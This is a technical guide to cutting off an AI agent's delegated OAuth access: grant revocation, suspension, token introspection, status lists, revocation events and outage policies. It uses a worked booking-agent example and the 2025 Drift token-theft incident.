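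The request would also log Ana out on all her devices and stop her other agents along with this one. That is reasonable if someone has taken over her account, but excessive if one agent is repeating a failed booking. An attacker who could send these requests could lock people out at will. Parecki recommends that the caller prove its identity with a signed statement that names this exact endpoint and expires after about five minutes. Each caller should also be able to act only on users from its own organisation.

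The draft is not a standard. It was an individual submission with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and Parecki's latest version expired in late August 2026. Okta, where Parecki works, nevertheless has a live implementation that revokes all of a user's tokens and sessions and requires the caller to have a specific permission. But implementations differ. Auth0's documentation calls the field that identifies the user `subject`, whereas the draft has called it `sub_id` since version 03. Two products that both support "Global Token Revocation" may therefore not work together, so a buyer should test the actual pair.

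No finished standard yet lets an outside party cancel one agent's grant without affecting the user's other access. Kumar's expired draft has an endpoint for deleting a grant, but most designers will have to build their own. The endpoint should accept a grant identifier and check that the caller is Ana, her administrator or an approved monitoring tool. It should then cancel the refresh token, the access tokens and any authority the agent has passed on.

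### When to suspend and when to revoke

If Ana revokes the grant over a false alarm, she has to approve everything again. Suspension avoids this by keeping the grant in place.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Their aim is to avoid confusing revocation with deletion, so that records survive for later investigation. For Ana, the states could work like this:

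- A registered agent has an entry in the issuer's records, with an owner and a list of permitted tools, but holds no working tokens.
- An active agent can obtain tokens and use them.
- A suspended agent still has its grant, but the issuer refuses to renew its tokens and marks the existing ones as suspended.
- A retired agent has no grant and cannot return to work, though the issuer keeps its records. If Ana disputes a payment in January, they will show what the agent had permission to do in December.

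Surapani and colleagues list many events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, leaked credentials, unusual call patterns, detected injections and a change of model or prompt. Some of these seem better suited to suspension:

| Event | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished or cancelled | Revoke | The agent no longer needs the authority |
| A token has leaked | Revoke | Lifting a suspension would also make the thief's copy work again |
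| The agent makes unusual calls | Suspend | It may be a false alarm |
| Someone suspects a prompt injection | Suspend, then investigate | The grant may be sound once someone has removed the planted text |
| The agent gains a new tool or model | Suspend until Ana approves | She agreed to something different |

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a tool that gives it access to email or payments, without any change to its code. They call for a new approval when that happens.

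The 2013 standard has no request for suspending a token, and a revoked token can't be used again. In Apigee, a Google Cloud product for controlling access to web services, however, an operator can re-approve a revoked token at any time before it expires. Revoking and re-approving a token doesn't change its expiry time.

On a server without this feature, a designer can get most of the benefit by marking the grant as suspended and refusing renewals. Ana's agent would then stop when its current ten-minute token expired, or sooner if the server also cancelled that token. The server should present the refusal as temporary, because client software often discards a refresh token that the server reports as invalid.

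It makes sense to let more people suspend an agent than revoke it. An automatic monitor should also be able to suspend the agent on weak evidence, since a mistaken suspension delays Ana by only an hour or so. Only Ana or an administrator should be able to lift the suspension, and if neither does so within, say, a day, the issuer should revoke the grant. Otherwise, dormant grants that someone could reactivate will accumulate.

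Neither response reverses an action the agent has already taken. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo and is about to pay $847. They argue that if the user cancels at that point, the agent's authority to pay should end too, but they found no standardised mechanism for this in the work they reviewed. A booking service can make a charge after cancellation less likely by checking the token's status again just before it charges the card.

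### The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025

In 2025, Salesloft had to revoke tokens for customers of Drift, its AI chat agent for business websites, after an intruder stole the tokens from Drift's systems. The intruder didn't need to trick the chat agent. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support messages. In OAuth terms, Drift was the client, and Salesforce both issued the tokens and held the data.

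| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stores code, and later takes OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects the problem and, with Salesforce, revokes all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens there |
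| 27 August | Salesloft says that every Drift integration could be affected |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruder also stole tokens for Drift Email |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The account of the intrusion comes from notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. In the first, the company says it detected the problem "today", and Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's first advisory to 20 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the same date for the mass revocation.

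The revocation was quick once Salesloft knew about the theft, but it came 12 days after the first known data theft and two days after the last. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare saw no intruder activity after that day and learned of the breach on 23 August. A faster revocation endpoint would not have helped Cloudflare, but an alert on unusually large exports might have.

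The mass revocation also missed some tokens. On 9 August, the intruder used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, although Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google revoked those tokens after its own investigation, apparently about eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Salesforce could not have revoked them, because an issuer can cancel only the tokens it issued. A company whose agent connects to ten services therefore needs a list of all ten issuers, and a way to reach each one, before an incident.

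Tokens were only part of the clean-up:

- Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed for OAuth connections, which it said invalidated all affected tokens.
- Customers who had connected Drift with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, had to revoke them in each outside service themselves.
- Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account in Salesforce and revoked the integration's client identifier and secrets.
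- The stolen records contained further credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw the intruder looking for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support messages and replaced them all.

The same problem could arise with Ana's agent. If she has ever put a password in a calendar entry, revoking the agent's token does not invalidate the password, so she has to change it separately.

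Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later found that the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September. A customer who reconnected in August may therefore have given new tokens to a system that the intruder could still reach. It would have been safer to wait until Salesloft had closed the intruder's way in and replaced the client keys.

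## Checking status when the agent presents its token

Suppose Ana's agent holds a self-contained token that expires on Friday, and she revokes the grant on Wednesday at 10:00. A service can find out about the revocation by asking the issuer about the token or by looking it up in a status list the service has downloaded.

### The order of the checks

The booking service should check every request in this order:

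1. Signature. The service uses a public key that it holds for a trusted issuer to confirm that the issuer produced the token.
2. Issuer. The `iss` field must exactly match the identifier of the issuer that owns the key.
3. Audience. The `aud` field must include the booking service's own address.
4. Expiry. The current time must be before `exp`.
5. Scope. The token must permit this particular request. For a 120-euro payment, it needs the payment permission, and the booking service's own records must show that the agent has at least 120 euros left to spend.
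6. Current status. The issuer must not have revoked or suspended the token.

The first two checks overlap because the service has to read `iss` to know which key to use. Bertocci lists the issuer and audience checks before the signature check, but the order doesn't affect the result because a token has to pass every check. He lets each service decide how scope applies to a request.

The service checks a token's status last so that it doesn't download a status list for a forged or expired token. Checking expiry first also keeps the service from mistaking a missing list for an outage, because Looker and colleagues let an issuer stop publishing a status list once every token on it has expired.

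A service can cache the result of a token's signature check because the token never changes, but it can't rely on a cached status in the same way because the status can change. If the booking service checks the token once and then opens its own login session for the agent, it may miss a revocation for as long as that session lasts.

### Introspection

Introspection is the standard way to ask the issuer about a token. Asking has a cost, because it adds a network step, and so a delay, to each transaction, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a request in which the resource server sends the token to the issuer:

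```http
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Accept: application/json
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Bearer (the booking service's own credential)

token=(the agent's access token)&token_type_hint=access_token
```

At 09:59 on Wednesday, the issuer might reply:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "sub": "user-ana-31",
  "client_id": "tripbooker",
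  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "scope": "bookings:pay:total_eur_500",
  "exp": 1797012000,
  "jti": "tok-9f41"
}
```

Only `active` is compulsory. The scope here leaves out the calendar permission, because an issuer may tell each service only what concerns it. At 10:01, after Ana has revoked the grant, the reply is much shorter:

```json
{ "active": false }
```

The issuer gives the same reply whether the token has expired, never existed, or is one the booking service has no right to ask about. Richer recommends adding no explanation, so that callers learn little about the issuer's records. But a booking service with a mistake in its registration could then see every token as inactive without being able to tell why. Booking services also can't distinguish a suspended token from a revoked one, so they can't advise the agent to try again later.

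The resource server relies on the issuer's answer, so Richer requires the issuer to make every applicable check, including whether the token has been revoked. An endpoint that only decoded Ana's token and checked its signature and expiry would return `true` until Friday, even if it had been revoked. A buyer can test for this fault by revoking a token and introspecting it.

Callers have to authenticate to the endpoint, because otherwise a stranger could send it guesses until one turned out to be a valid token. The booking service therefore needs credentials with every issuer whose tokens it accepts, which is manageable for a few issuers but becomes a serious burden when there are hundreds.

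Introspection works for both reference tokens and self-contained tokens. With a reference token, the booking service can learn what the agent may do only from the introspection reply. The service can already read the contents of a self-contained token like Ana's, so it mainly needs the value of `active` from the reply.

### Caching an answer

At 10 calls a second, Ana's agent would cause 10 introspection requests a second. Richer allows a service to cache the reply and reuse it, but warns that a revoked token can keep working while the service relies on the cached reply.

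If the booking service caches each reply for 60 seconds, the agent can make up to 600 calls after Ana revokes the grant, or up to 3,000 if the service caches each reply for 300 seconds. If the access token lasts ten minutes, caching the reply for ten minutes makes introspection almost pointless, because the token would expire by then anyway.

The only fixed limit Richer sets is that a service must not cache a reply past the `exp` time given in that reply. This offers little protection when the token is long-lived. The booking service could cache a reply from Wednesday morning until Friday evening and still comply, so it needs its own maximum cache time.

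The maximum cache time can depend on the request. A calendar service might reasonably cache a token's status for 60 seconds when an agent is reading entries, while a booking service should check the status afresh for every payment, because payments are few and hard to undo.

### Signed answers

An ordinary introspection reply is unsigned. HTTPS lets the booking service verify that the reply came from the issuer, but the service can't prove this to anyone else later, because it could have written the reply itself.

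Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection*, a standard from January 2025, add a signed form for cases where a service needs stronger assurance, including those where the issuer accepts liability for its answer. The booking service asks for it by setting the `Accept` line of its request to `application/token-introspection+jwt`. Once decoded, the reply might contain:

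```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",   // the service that asked
  "iat": 1796810370,                  // answered Wednesday, 09:59:30 UTC
  "token_introspection": {
    "active": true,
    "scope": "bookings:pay:total_eur_500",
    "exp": 1797012000,
    "jti": "tok-9f41"
  }
}
```

If the booking service charges Ana's card at 09:59:31 and she later says she had already cancelled, the signed reply is good evidence that the issuer still treated the token as active one second earlier. But the reply is only useful if it identifies the token. The `jti` field, which does this, is optional, so the booking service should ask the issuer to include it.

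Signed refusals are weaker evidence. When a token is inactive, the standard allows the issuer to include only `"active": false` in the inner object. The signature therefore proves that the issuer refused some token for this service at a certain time, but not which token.

A signed reply also resembles an access token, since both have the same issuer and audience. An attacker might try to present one as the other. To prevent this, the reply has its own type, `token-introspection+jwt`, and resource servers must check the type of every access token they receive.

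### What the issuer learns from each query

The issuer learns from every introspection request which service has received Ana's token and when. Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov warn that this also indicates when the user is using the client. That inference is weaker for an agent that works overnight while Ana sleeps, but the pattern of services can reveal more than the times. If the agent contacts a hotel in Lisbon and then a clinic there, the issuer may be able to guess the purpose of her trip without seeing any of the bookings.

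Caching reduces the number of entries in this record, but the record still names the services. Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov require implementers to deliver the information another way, such as inside the access token, if this disclosure is unacceptable. That works for Ana's permissions, which are fixed when the token is issued, but not for the token's current status. A status list can supply the status without naming the token.

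### The format of a status list

The Internet Engineering Task Force approved the Token Status List specification on 4 June 2026. Looker and colleagues produced version 21 later that month. In November the text was still in its first edit before publication, so it doesn't yet have an RFC number.

The issuer builds a list as follows:

1. It chooses how many bits to use for each token: 1, 2, 4 or 8.
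2. It creates an array of bytes with room for every token, normally filled with zeros.
3. It writes each token's status at that token's position.
4. It compresses the array with DEFLATE, the method commonly used in zip files, and stores the result in a format called ZLIB.
5. It converts the compressed bytes to text and signs them inside a JSON Web Token.

Ana's token has position 4812 in list 7, which uses one bit per token. A byte holds eight bits, and 4812 divided by 8 is 601 with a remainder of 4. The specification numbers bytes from 0 and counts the bits in each byte from the least significant, which is the one on the right. Ana's entry is therefore bit 4 of byte 601. If her neighbours' tokens are all valid, that byte changes like this when she revokes:

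```text
Bit number            7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0
Before revocation     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
After revocation      0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

A service that counted from the left would read bit 3, which belongs to token 4811, and would accept Ana's revoked token. This short Python function does the lookup correctly for any of the four sizes:

```python
import base64, zlib

def read_status(lst, bits, idx):
    padded = lst + "=" * (-len(lst) % 4)
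    data = zlib.decompress(base64.urlsafe_b64decode(padded))
    byte_number, first_bit = divmod(idx * bits, 8)
    if idx < 0 or byte_number >= len(data):
        raise ValueError("No status available: refuse the token")
    return (data[byte_number] >> first_bit) & (2**bits - 1)
```

Looker and colleagues supply test lists with known contents. One has 1,048,576 entries, of which 11 are revoked. A developer should test the lookup against these lists before relying on it, because a faulty lookup will appear to work on a list in which nearly every entry is 0.

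The values have these meanings:

| Value | Meaning | What the booking service should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Valid | Accept the token if it passed the other checks |
| 1 | Invalid, which includes revoked | Refuse it |
| 2 | Suspended | Refuse it for now |
| 3 and 12 to 15 | Whatever the particular application defines | Refuse it unless the issuer has explained the value |
| All others | Reserved for future use | Refuse it |

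In a two-bit list, Ana's entry would be the lowest two bits of byte 1203, and a suspended token would have the bits `10`.

### The signed wrapper and its time limits

The signed wrapper for list 7 could contain:

```jsonc
{
  "sub": "https://auth.example/statuslists/7",  // same as uri in Ana's token
  "iat": 1796810460,   // built Wednesday, 10:01:00 UTC
  "exp": 1796811360,   // unusable from 10:16:00
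  "ttl": 300,          // look for a newer copy after 300 seconds
  "status_list": {
    "bits": 1,
    "lst": "(the compressed array, as text)"
  }
}
```

The wrapper's header must also give its type as `statuslist+jwt`. The specification permits a shared secret key in place of a signature, but anyone who can check such a list can also forge one. Looker and colleagues advise implementers who are unsure to use signatures.

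`ttl`, short for "time to live", is the number of seconds a service may keep the list before it should look for a newer one. `exp` is the moment after which the service must not rely on the list. After `ttl` runs out but before `exp`, the service should try to replace its copy but may still use it. Both fields override the caching instructions normally sent with a web page.

Both are recommended rather than required, so the booking service needs limits for lists that omit them or give unreasonable values. The sample list in the specification has a `ttl` of 12 hours and expires 7,000 days (about 19 years) after its creation. These numbers are only illustrative, but an issuer that copied the `ttl` could leave Ana's agent running for 12 hours after she revoked its token, long enough for 432,000 calls. A `ttl` of one second would make every service download the list continually. Looker and colleagues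 recommend that clients set upper and lower bounds.

### How stale a list can be

Suppose the issuer rebuilds the list every 60 seconds and the booking service keeps each copy for 300 seconds. In an unlucky case, this happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The issuer builds a list that shows Ana's token as valid |
| 10:00:01 | Ana revokes the grant |
| 10:00:59 | The booking service downloads the list built at 10:00:00 |
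| 10:01:00 | The issuer builds a new list that shows the token as revoked |
| 10:05:59 | The booking service downloads a new list and refuses the agent |

The agent keeps its access for 358 seconds. The longest possible delay is close to 360 seconds, the sum of the rebuild interval and the cache time, which is long enough for about 3,600 calls. If Ana revokes the token at a time unrelated to either cycle, the average delay is 180 seconds. Delays in signing or distributing the list add to these figures, as does caching by a hosting company.

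The booking service can shorten the delay by timing its next download from when the issuer built the list instead of when the service fetched it. In the example, it would download the list again at 10:05:00, and the longest delay would fall to about 300 seconds. Looker and colleagues describe this method as suitable for critical uses, but in general they recommend timing from the download because that spreads requests out, while timing from the build brings every service back at the same moment.

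Reducing the cache time usually helps more. With a 60-second rebuild interval and a 60-second cache, the longest delay is about 120 seconds. If the booking service downloads a new list before every payment, the longest delay falls to about 60 seconds. Rebuilding the list as soon as someone revokes a token would remove most of the remaining delay.

The service should check `iat` each time it downloads a list. If the issuer's list-building program has crashed but its web server is still running, every download will succeed and return the same old list.

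### The size of a status list

An appendix by Looker and colleagues gives the compressed size of one-bit lists, which depends on how many tokens the list covers and what share of them the issuer has revoked:

| Tokens on the list | 0.01% revoked | 1% revoked | 10% revoked | 50% revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 81 bytes | 1.4 KB | 6.9 KB | 12.2 KB |
| 1 million | 442 bytes | 13.7 KB | 67.6 KB | 122.1 KB |
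| 10 million | 3.8 KB | 135.4 KB | 672.9 KB | 1.2 MB |
| 100 million | 38.3 KB | 1.3 MB | 6.6 MB | 11.9 MB |

These figures exclude the signature and other fields. Converting the compressed bytes to text makes them about a third larger, though ordinary web compression can undo some of that increase.

They also estimate the size of a list of the revoked tokens' 128-bit identifiers. With a million tokens and 1% revoked, this list takes 157.7 KB, more than 11 times as much as the bit array. The bit array is smaller at every size and revocation rate they tested.

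Compression works best when nearly all the entries are the same. When half the entries are revoked and scattered at random, it saves almost nothing. Issuers of agent tokens may get closer to half than other issuers do, because it is good practice to revoke a token when its task is finished. If the tokens last for days and half of them are on the list as finished, the list for a million tokens takes up about 122 KB instead of 14 KB, which is still a modest download. An issuer can also split its tokens among several lists, or group them by expiry date so that it can retire whole lists early.

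A very uniform list can expand about a thousandfold when decompressed. If an issuer had revoked all of 100 million tokens, the list would be 11.9 KB compressed and 11.9 MB decompressed. The booking service should set a maximum decompressed size so that a faulty or malicious list can't exhaust its memory.

### What a status list reveals

A shared list hides from the issuer which token a service is checking, but others can read the list too. The booking service can save the position of Ana's token, keep checking it after her trip, and learn when she revoked or suspended her agent. Looker and colleagues suggest reissuing tokens regularly, each with a new position, which happens automatically with ten-minute access tokens.

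Outsiders can compare successive copies of a list to estimate how many tokens an issuer revokes. If several entries change together, outsiders may also guess that those tokens belong to the same person or group. An issuer can add decoy entries to disguise its numbers. Suspending a token reveals more than revoking it, since suspension suggests that someone is investigating. Looker and colleagues advise considering whether revoking and reissuing the token would be enough.

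They also define an optional way to request the list as it stood at an earlier time, but recommend against offering it without a strong reason. Such a request could help settle Ana's dispute about a payment, but the booking service can get much the same evidence by saving the signed list it relied on when it charged her card. Saving the list departs from their advice to delete old lists, so it makes sense only for payments and similar requests.

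### Choosing a method for each request

| | Introspection | Status list |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after revocation | None, unless the service caches replies | Up to the rebuild interval plus the cache time |
| What the issuer sees | The token, the service and the time | A download by the service |
| Credentials needed with the issuer | Yes | Usually none |
| Can show suspension | No | Yes, with two or more bits |
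| Works during a short outage | Only from cached replies | Yes, until the list expires |

An issuer can offer both a status list and introspection, as Ana's does. The calendar service can then check the status list when her agent reads entries, while the booking service introspects the token immediately before each payment. The issuer learns when the agent pays for something, but not each time it reads her calendar. If the two sources show different statuses, the service should refuse the token, because one of them is probably out of date.

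### When the status source is unavailable

Sooner or later, a service will be unable to reach the introspection endpoint or download a new list. It must then accept or reject tokens whose current status it can't check.

The specifications only partly cover what to do when a status check fails. Richer sets no rule for an introspection endpoint that doesn't answer. In January 2026, Orie Steele, a reviewer at the Internet Engineering Task Force, objected that the draft by Looker and colleagues only recommended refusing a token whose position was outside the list. He asked what it would mean to accept a token whose status was unknown. The draft now requires refusal in that case, but still only recommends it when other checks fail.

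Suppose the status source fails for an hour, and Ana revoked her grant just too late for the services to hear of it. The three simplest policies have these results:

| Policy | Ana's revoked agent | Agents that nobody has revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all requests | Can do nothing | Stop work for the hour |
| Accept all requests | Can make up to 36,000 calls and spend what remains of the 500 euros | Work normally |
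| Refuse only consequential requests | Can make up to 36,000 calendar reads but no payments | Can read but not pay |

Refusing all requests when token status can't be checked is the safest policy for any single request, but it means a fault at one issuer stops every agent that depends on it. An attacker could cause the same stoppage by flooding the status server. After a few stoppages, operators may be tempted to switch the check off.

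Accepting everything is worse, because an attacker who has stolen Ana's token can stop her cancellation from taking effect by keeping the status source offline. If the token lasts until Friday, the attacker could have two days of access.

Refusing only consequential requests is the best of the three, but it depends on a sensible definition of "consequential". Payments, outgoing messages, deletions and changes to permissions clearly qualify. Reading can qualify too, since the intruder who used Drift's stolen tokens did harm just by copying data. A service should treat bulk exports like payments and limit how long and how much an agent can read without a status check.

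The time limit can apply to the age of the last known status. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that the component admitting an agent's actions should rely on revocation information only until it reaches a fixed age, and refuse every action after that. This rule seems too strict if payments and calendar reads share one limit, but it works well if each has its own.

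The service can limit the amount by counting calls. South suggests credentials that permit only a set number of operations, which limits the possible harm even when revocation is late. A service can do the same during an outage by allowing each grant, say, 100 reads. It should count by grant rather than by token, because otherwise the agent could get another 100 by renewing its token. Each service keeps its own count, so an agent with access to two services could make 200 reads.

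With the list from the earlier example, which has a 300-second `ttl` and expires 15 minutes after the issuer builds it, a reasonable policy would be:

| Latest status information | Calendar reads | Payments and bulk exports |
|---|---|---|
| List within its `ttl` | Accept | Accept if introspection confirms that the token is active |
| List past its `ttl` but not expired, and no newer copy available | Accept up to 100 reads per grant | Refuse unless introspection still works |
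| List expired, or never downloaded | Refuse | Refuse unless introspection still works |

Under this policy, an attacker who blocks both sources cannot make payments and can read the calendar for at most 15 minutes after the issuer built the last list. If the issuer sets a later `exp`, honest agents can keep working through longer outages, but a revoked agent gets the same extra time.

The payment software needs more than a "valid" result to apply the policy. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, recommends that a status result include its source, when it was observed and how fresh it is. Under this proposal, whether cached material can still be used depends on its freshness and the risk involved. If the booking service's status component returns these details, the payment software can refuse a result that would be good enough for reading a calendar.

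A service using reference tokens has to refuse the request if it can't reach the issuer and has no cached reply, because it can't tell whose token it has received or what the token permits.

A service that refuses a request because of an outage should return a temporary error, such as a 503, rather than `invalid_token`. An `invalid_token` error would often prompt the agent's software to request a new token from an issuer that may already be having problems. If the introspection endpoint returns a 401, the issuer has rejected the booking service's own credentials, so the service should alert its operators and treat the agent's status as unknown.

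Issuers can make outages rarer by keeping copies of the signed list at several hosting companies, none of which can change its contents. Introspection is harder to duplicate, since each copy needs access to the issuer's current records and the authority to answer on the issuer's behalf. If a payment can't wait, Ana can still log in to the booking service and make it herself, because her own access doesn't depend on the agent's token.

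## Sending revocation notices to resource servers

Introspection and status lists both require the resource server to look up a token's status. An issuer can instead notify each resource server as soon as Ana revokes her grant. The resource server records the revocation and checks incoming tokens against that record, so it doesn't have to contact another server when the agent calls.

### The specifications and their status

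The OpenID Foundation, which develops open standards for digital identity, publishes the main specifications for revocation notices. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how two organisations set up a channel and exchange signed security notices. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually called CAEP, defines specific notices to send over that channel. The relevant one is `session-revoked`, which reports that a session has lost its access. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", although none of its sample events involves an AI agent.

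The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced both as Final Specifications on 16 September 2025, so their text will not change. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that need to work together. The profile includes `session-revoked` among its use cases but doesn't require a product to support them all, so a buyer should ask whether a product supports that event. Support is still developing. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Keycloak, an open-source identity server, has only an experimental feature for sending these events.

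### Setting up a stream

The framework calls the sender a transmitter, the recipient a receiver, and the arrangement between them a stream. In Ana's case, the issuer is the transmitter and the booking service is a receiver. The booking service sets up the stream as follows:

1. It downloads the issuer's configuration from `https://auth.example/.well-known/ssf-configuration` and checks that the `issuer` value matches the address it used.
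2. It authenticates to the issuer and asks for a stream, listing the events it wants and choosing between push delivery and polling.
3. It reads the issuer's reply, which gives the events that the issuer will actually send, and confirms that `session-revoked` is among them.
4. It registers the subjects it wants to hear about, such as Ana, unless the issuer includes everyone by default.
5. It asks for a test message, called a verification event.

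Registering a subject can fail without an error. The issuer may return a success code and still send no events about Ana, for example because she has asked it not to share them. The booking service also receives no events about her if it registers `ana@company.example` but the issuer's events use `user-ana-31`, because simple subjects match only when they are identical.

Complex subjects, which combine several identifiers, match less strictly, because a field missing from either the registered subject or the event's subject counts as a match. The booking service can therefore register a complex subject containing only Ana's user identifier and still receive events that also identify her agent.

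Revocations may be rare, so a quiet stream looks the same as a broken one. To tell them apart, the booking service can regularly send a verification request with a random string that the issuer must return in a verification event. These requests also keep the stream open, because an issuer may close it after a period of inactivity. On a push stream, receiving events doesn't count as activity.

### A `session-revoked` event for Ana's agent

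If Ana revokes the grant at 10:00:00 on Wednesday, the issuer could send this event one second later:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "jti": "event-2207",                // identifies this event, not a token
  "iat": 1796810401,                  // event created at 10:00:01 UTC
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
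      "iss": "https://auth.example",
      "sub": "user-ana-31"
    },
    "application": { "format": "opaque", "id": "agent-7c2" },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "grant-58" }
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "event_timestamp": 1796810400   // Ana revoked at 10:00:00 UTC
    }
  }
}
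```

The issuer signs the event as a JSON Web Token with the type `secevent+jwt`. The framework forbids the `exp` and `sub` fields to prevent confusion with access tokens.

The framework has no standard field for an OAuth grant. This example puts the grant in `session` and the agent in `application`, a convention the issuer and the booking service would have to agree on in advance. They could instead use the `jwt_id` format, which identifies a single token by its issuer and `jti`. That would work well if the agent held one token until Friday, but if it held several, the issuer would have to send an event for each.

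A receiver that processes only the `user` field might end all of Ana's sessions. The issuer can prevent this by declaring `application` and `session` critical, because a receiver must discard an event containing a critical field it can't process. But discarding the event would leave the agent running, so the two companies should test a real revocation before relying on the stream.

### Matching the event to tokens

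The booking service compares the event with the fields of Ana's token:

| Field in the event | Field in the token | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | `iss` and `sub` | `https://auth.example`, `user-ana-31` |
| `application` | `sub` inside `act` | `agent-7c2` |
| `session` | `grnt` | `grant-58` |

All the fields must match, because under CAEP a complex subject covers only the sessions that fit the whole combination.

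Now suppose the issuer's software was designed for human logins, so its revocation events identify only the user. The booking service caches each accepted token under the agent's identifier, so Ana's token is under `agent-7c2`. When the event arrives, the service looks up `user-ana-31`, finds nothing and takes no action. It has already acknowledged the event, so the issuer's log shows a successful delivery while the agent continues to make bookings.

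If the booking service also indexed its cache by user, the lookup would succeed, but the event would stop every agent Ana uses with the service and might log her out too. When Ana revokes only one agent or grant, the issuer should therefore identify it in the event. The booking service should index its cache by every identifier the issuer may send, and log any event that matches no cache entry.

Some of those unmatched events will be harmless, but others will concern tokens that the service hasn't seen yet. If Ana's agent first contacts the booking service at 11:00, the service had no cached token to delete at 10:00, and the agent's self-contained token will still pass the signature and expiry checks. The service therefore has to keep a record of the revocation.

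### The local deny list

A deny list is the resource server's own record of revocations. The entry for Ana's grant could be:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "match": {
    "sub": "user-ana-31",
    "act.sub": "agent-7c2",
    "grnt": "grant-58"
  },
  "issued_up_to": 1796810400,   // Wednesday, 10:00:00 UTC
  "drop_after": 1797188700      // Sunday, 19:05:00 UTC
}
```

The booking service rejects any token that matches these identifiers and has an `iat` no later than `issued_up_to`. This cutoff is most useful in an entry that identifies only a user or an agent. If Ana approves the same agent again at 11:00, its new token has a later `iat`, so the old entry doesn't block it.

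The service can drop an entry once every token it could match has expired, because the ordinary expiry check will refuse those tokens. The event doesn't give their expiry times, and the service may not have seen all of them, so it has to assume the longest lifetime the issuer allows. If that is 105 hours, the lifetime of Ana's token, a token issued just before the revocation could last until Sunday at 19:00. The service keeps the entry for five more minutes to allow for differences between clocks.

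With ten-minute tokens, the service could drop the entry at 10:15 on Wednesday. At 1,000 revocations an hour, the deny list would hold about 250 entries, compared with about 105,000 if tokens could last 105 hours. Either list would fit easily in an ordinary server's memory.

### Push delivery

In push delivery, the issuer sends the event to an address that the booking service supplied when it created the stream. Backman, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, standardised the request as RFC 8935:

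```http
POST /security-events HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.example
Content-Type: application/secevent+jwt
Accept: application/json
Authorization: (a credential that the booking service gave the issuer)

(the signed event)
```

The booking service confirms that the event is genuine, that the service is an intended recipient, and that it accepts events about this subject from this sender. It then stores the event and replies with a 202. It should do both before acting on the event, so the issuer doesn't have to wait. A 202 therefore doesn't show that the agent has lost access. Liu and colleagues reproduced cases in which a receiver stored a revocation but servers behind it kept accepting calls.

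Backman and colleagues note that these events "are not commands", so a receiver may ignore them. The issuer and the booking service therefore need a separate agreement on what the service will do after a `session-revoked` event, and how quickly.

The standard leaves the retry policy to the issuer. For revocations, a sensible policy would be:

| Result | What the issuer should do |
|---|---|
| 202 | Record the delivery and stop sending |
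| No reply, or a temporary server error | Send the event again, waiting longer after each attempt |
| `invalid_request` | Alert a developer, because the same event will probably fail again |
| `invalid_key` or `authentication_failed` | Correct the key or credential, then send the event again |
| `access_denied` | Renew any expired credentials and retry, then contact the service if it still refuses |

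If the 202 response is lost, the issuer can't tell whether the event arrived, so it should send the event again. The booking service must reply to the repeat as it would to a new event, and adding the same entry to a deny list twice does no harm. The issuer should keep resending until the service acknowledges the event or the last affected token expires, and should alert an operator if the first few attempts fail.

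### Polling

Some services can't accept incoming connections, often because they are behind a company firewall. They can collect events from the issuer instead, using RFC 8936, which Backman, Jones and colleagues define in *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (2020). After receiving Ana's event, the booking service could acknowledge it and ask for more in one request:

```http
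POST /events/booking HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: (the booking service's credential)

{ "ack": ["event-2207"], "returnImmediately": false }
```

With `returnImmediately` set to `false`, the issuer holds the request open until it has an event to send or a time limit runs out. This is called long polling, and it can deliver a revocation almost as quickly as push. In short polling, the issuer answers immediately even if it has nothing to send. A service that polls this way every 60 seconds may learn of a revocation nearly a minute late, after the agent has made up to 600 more calls.

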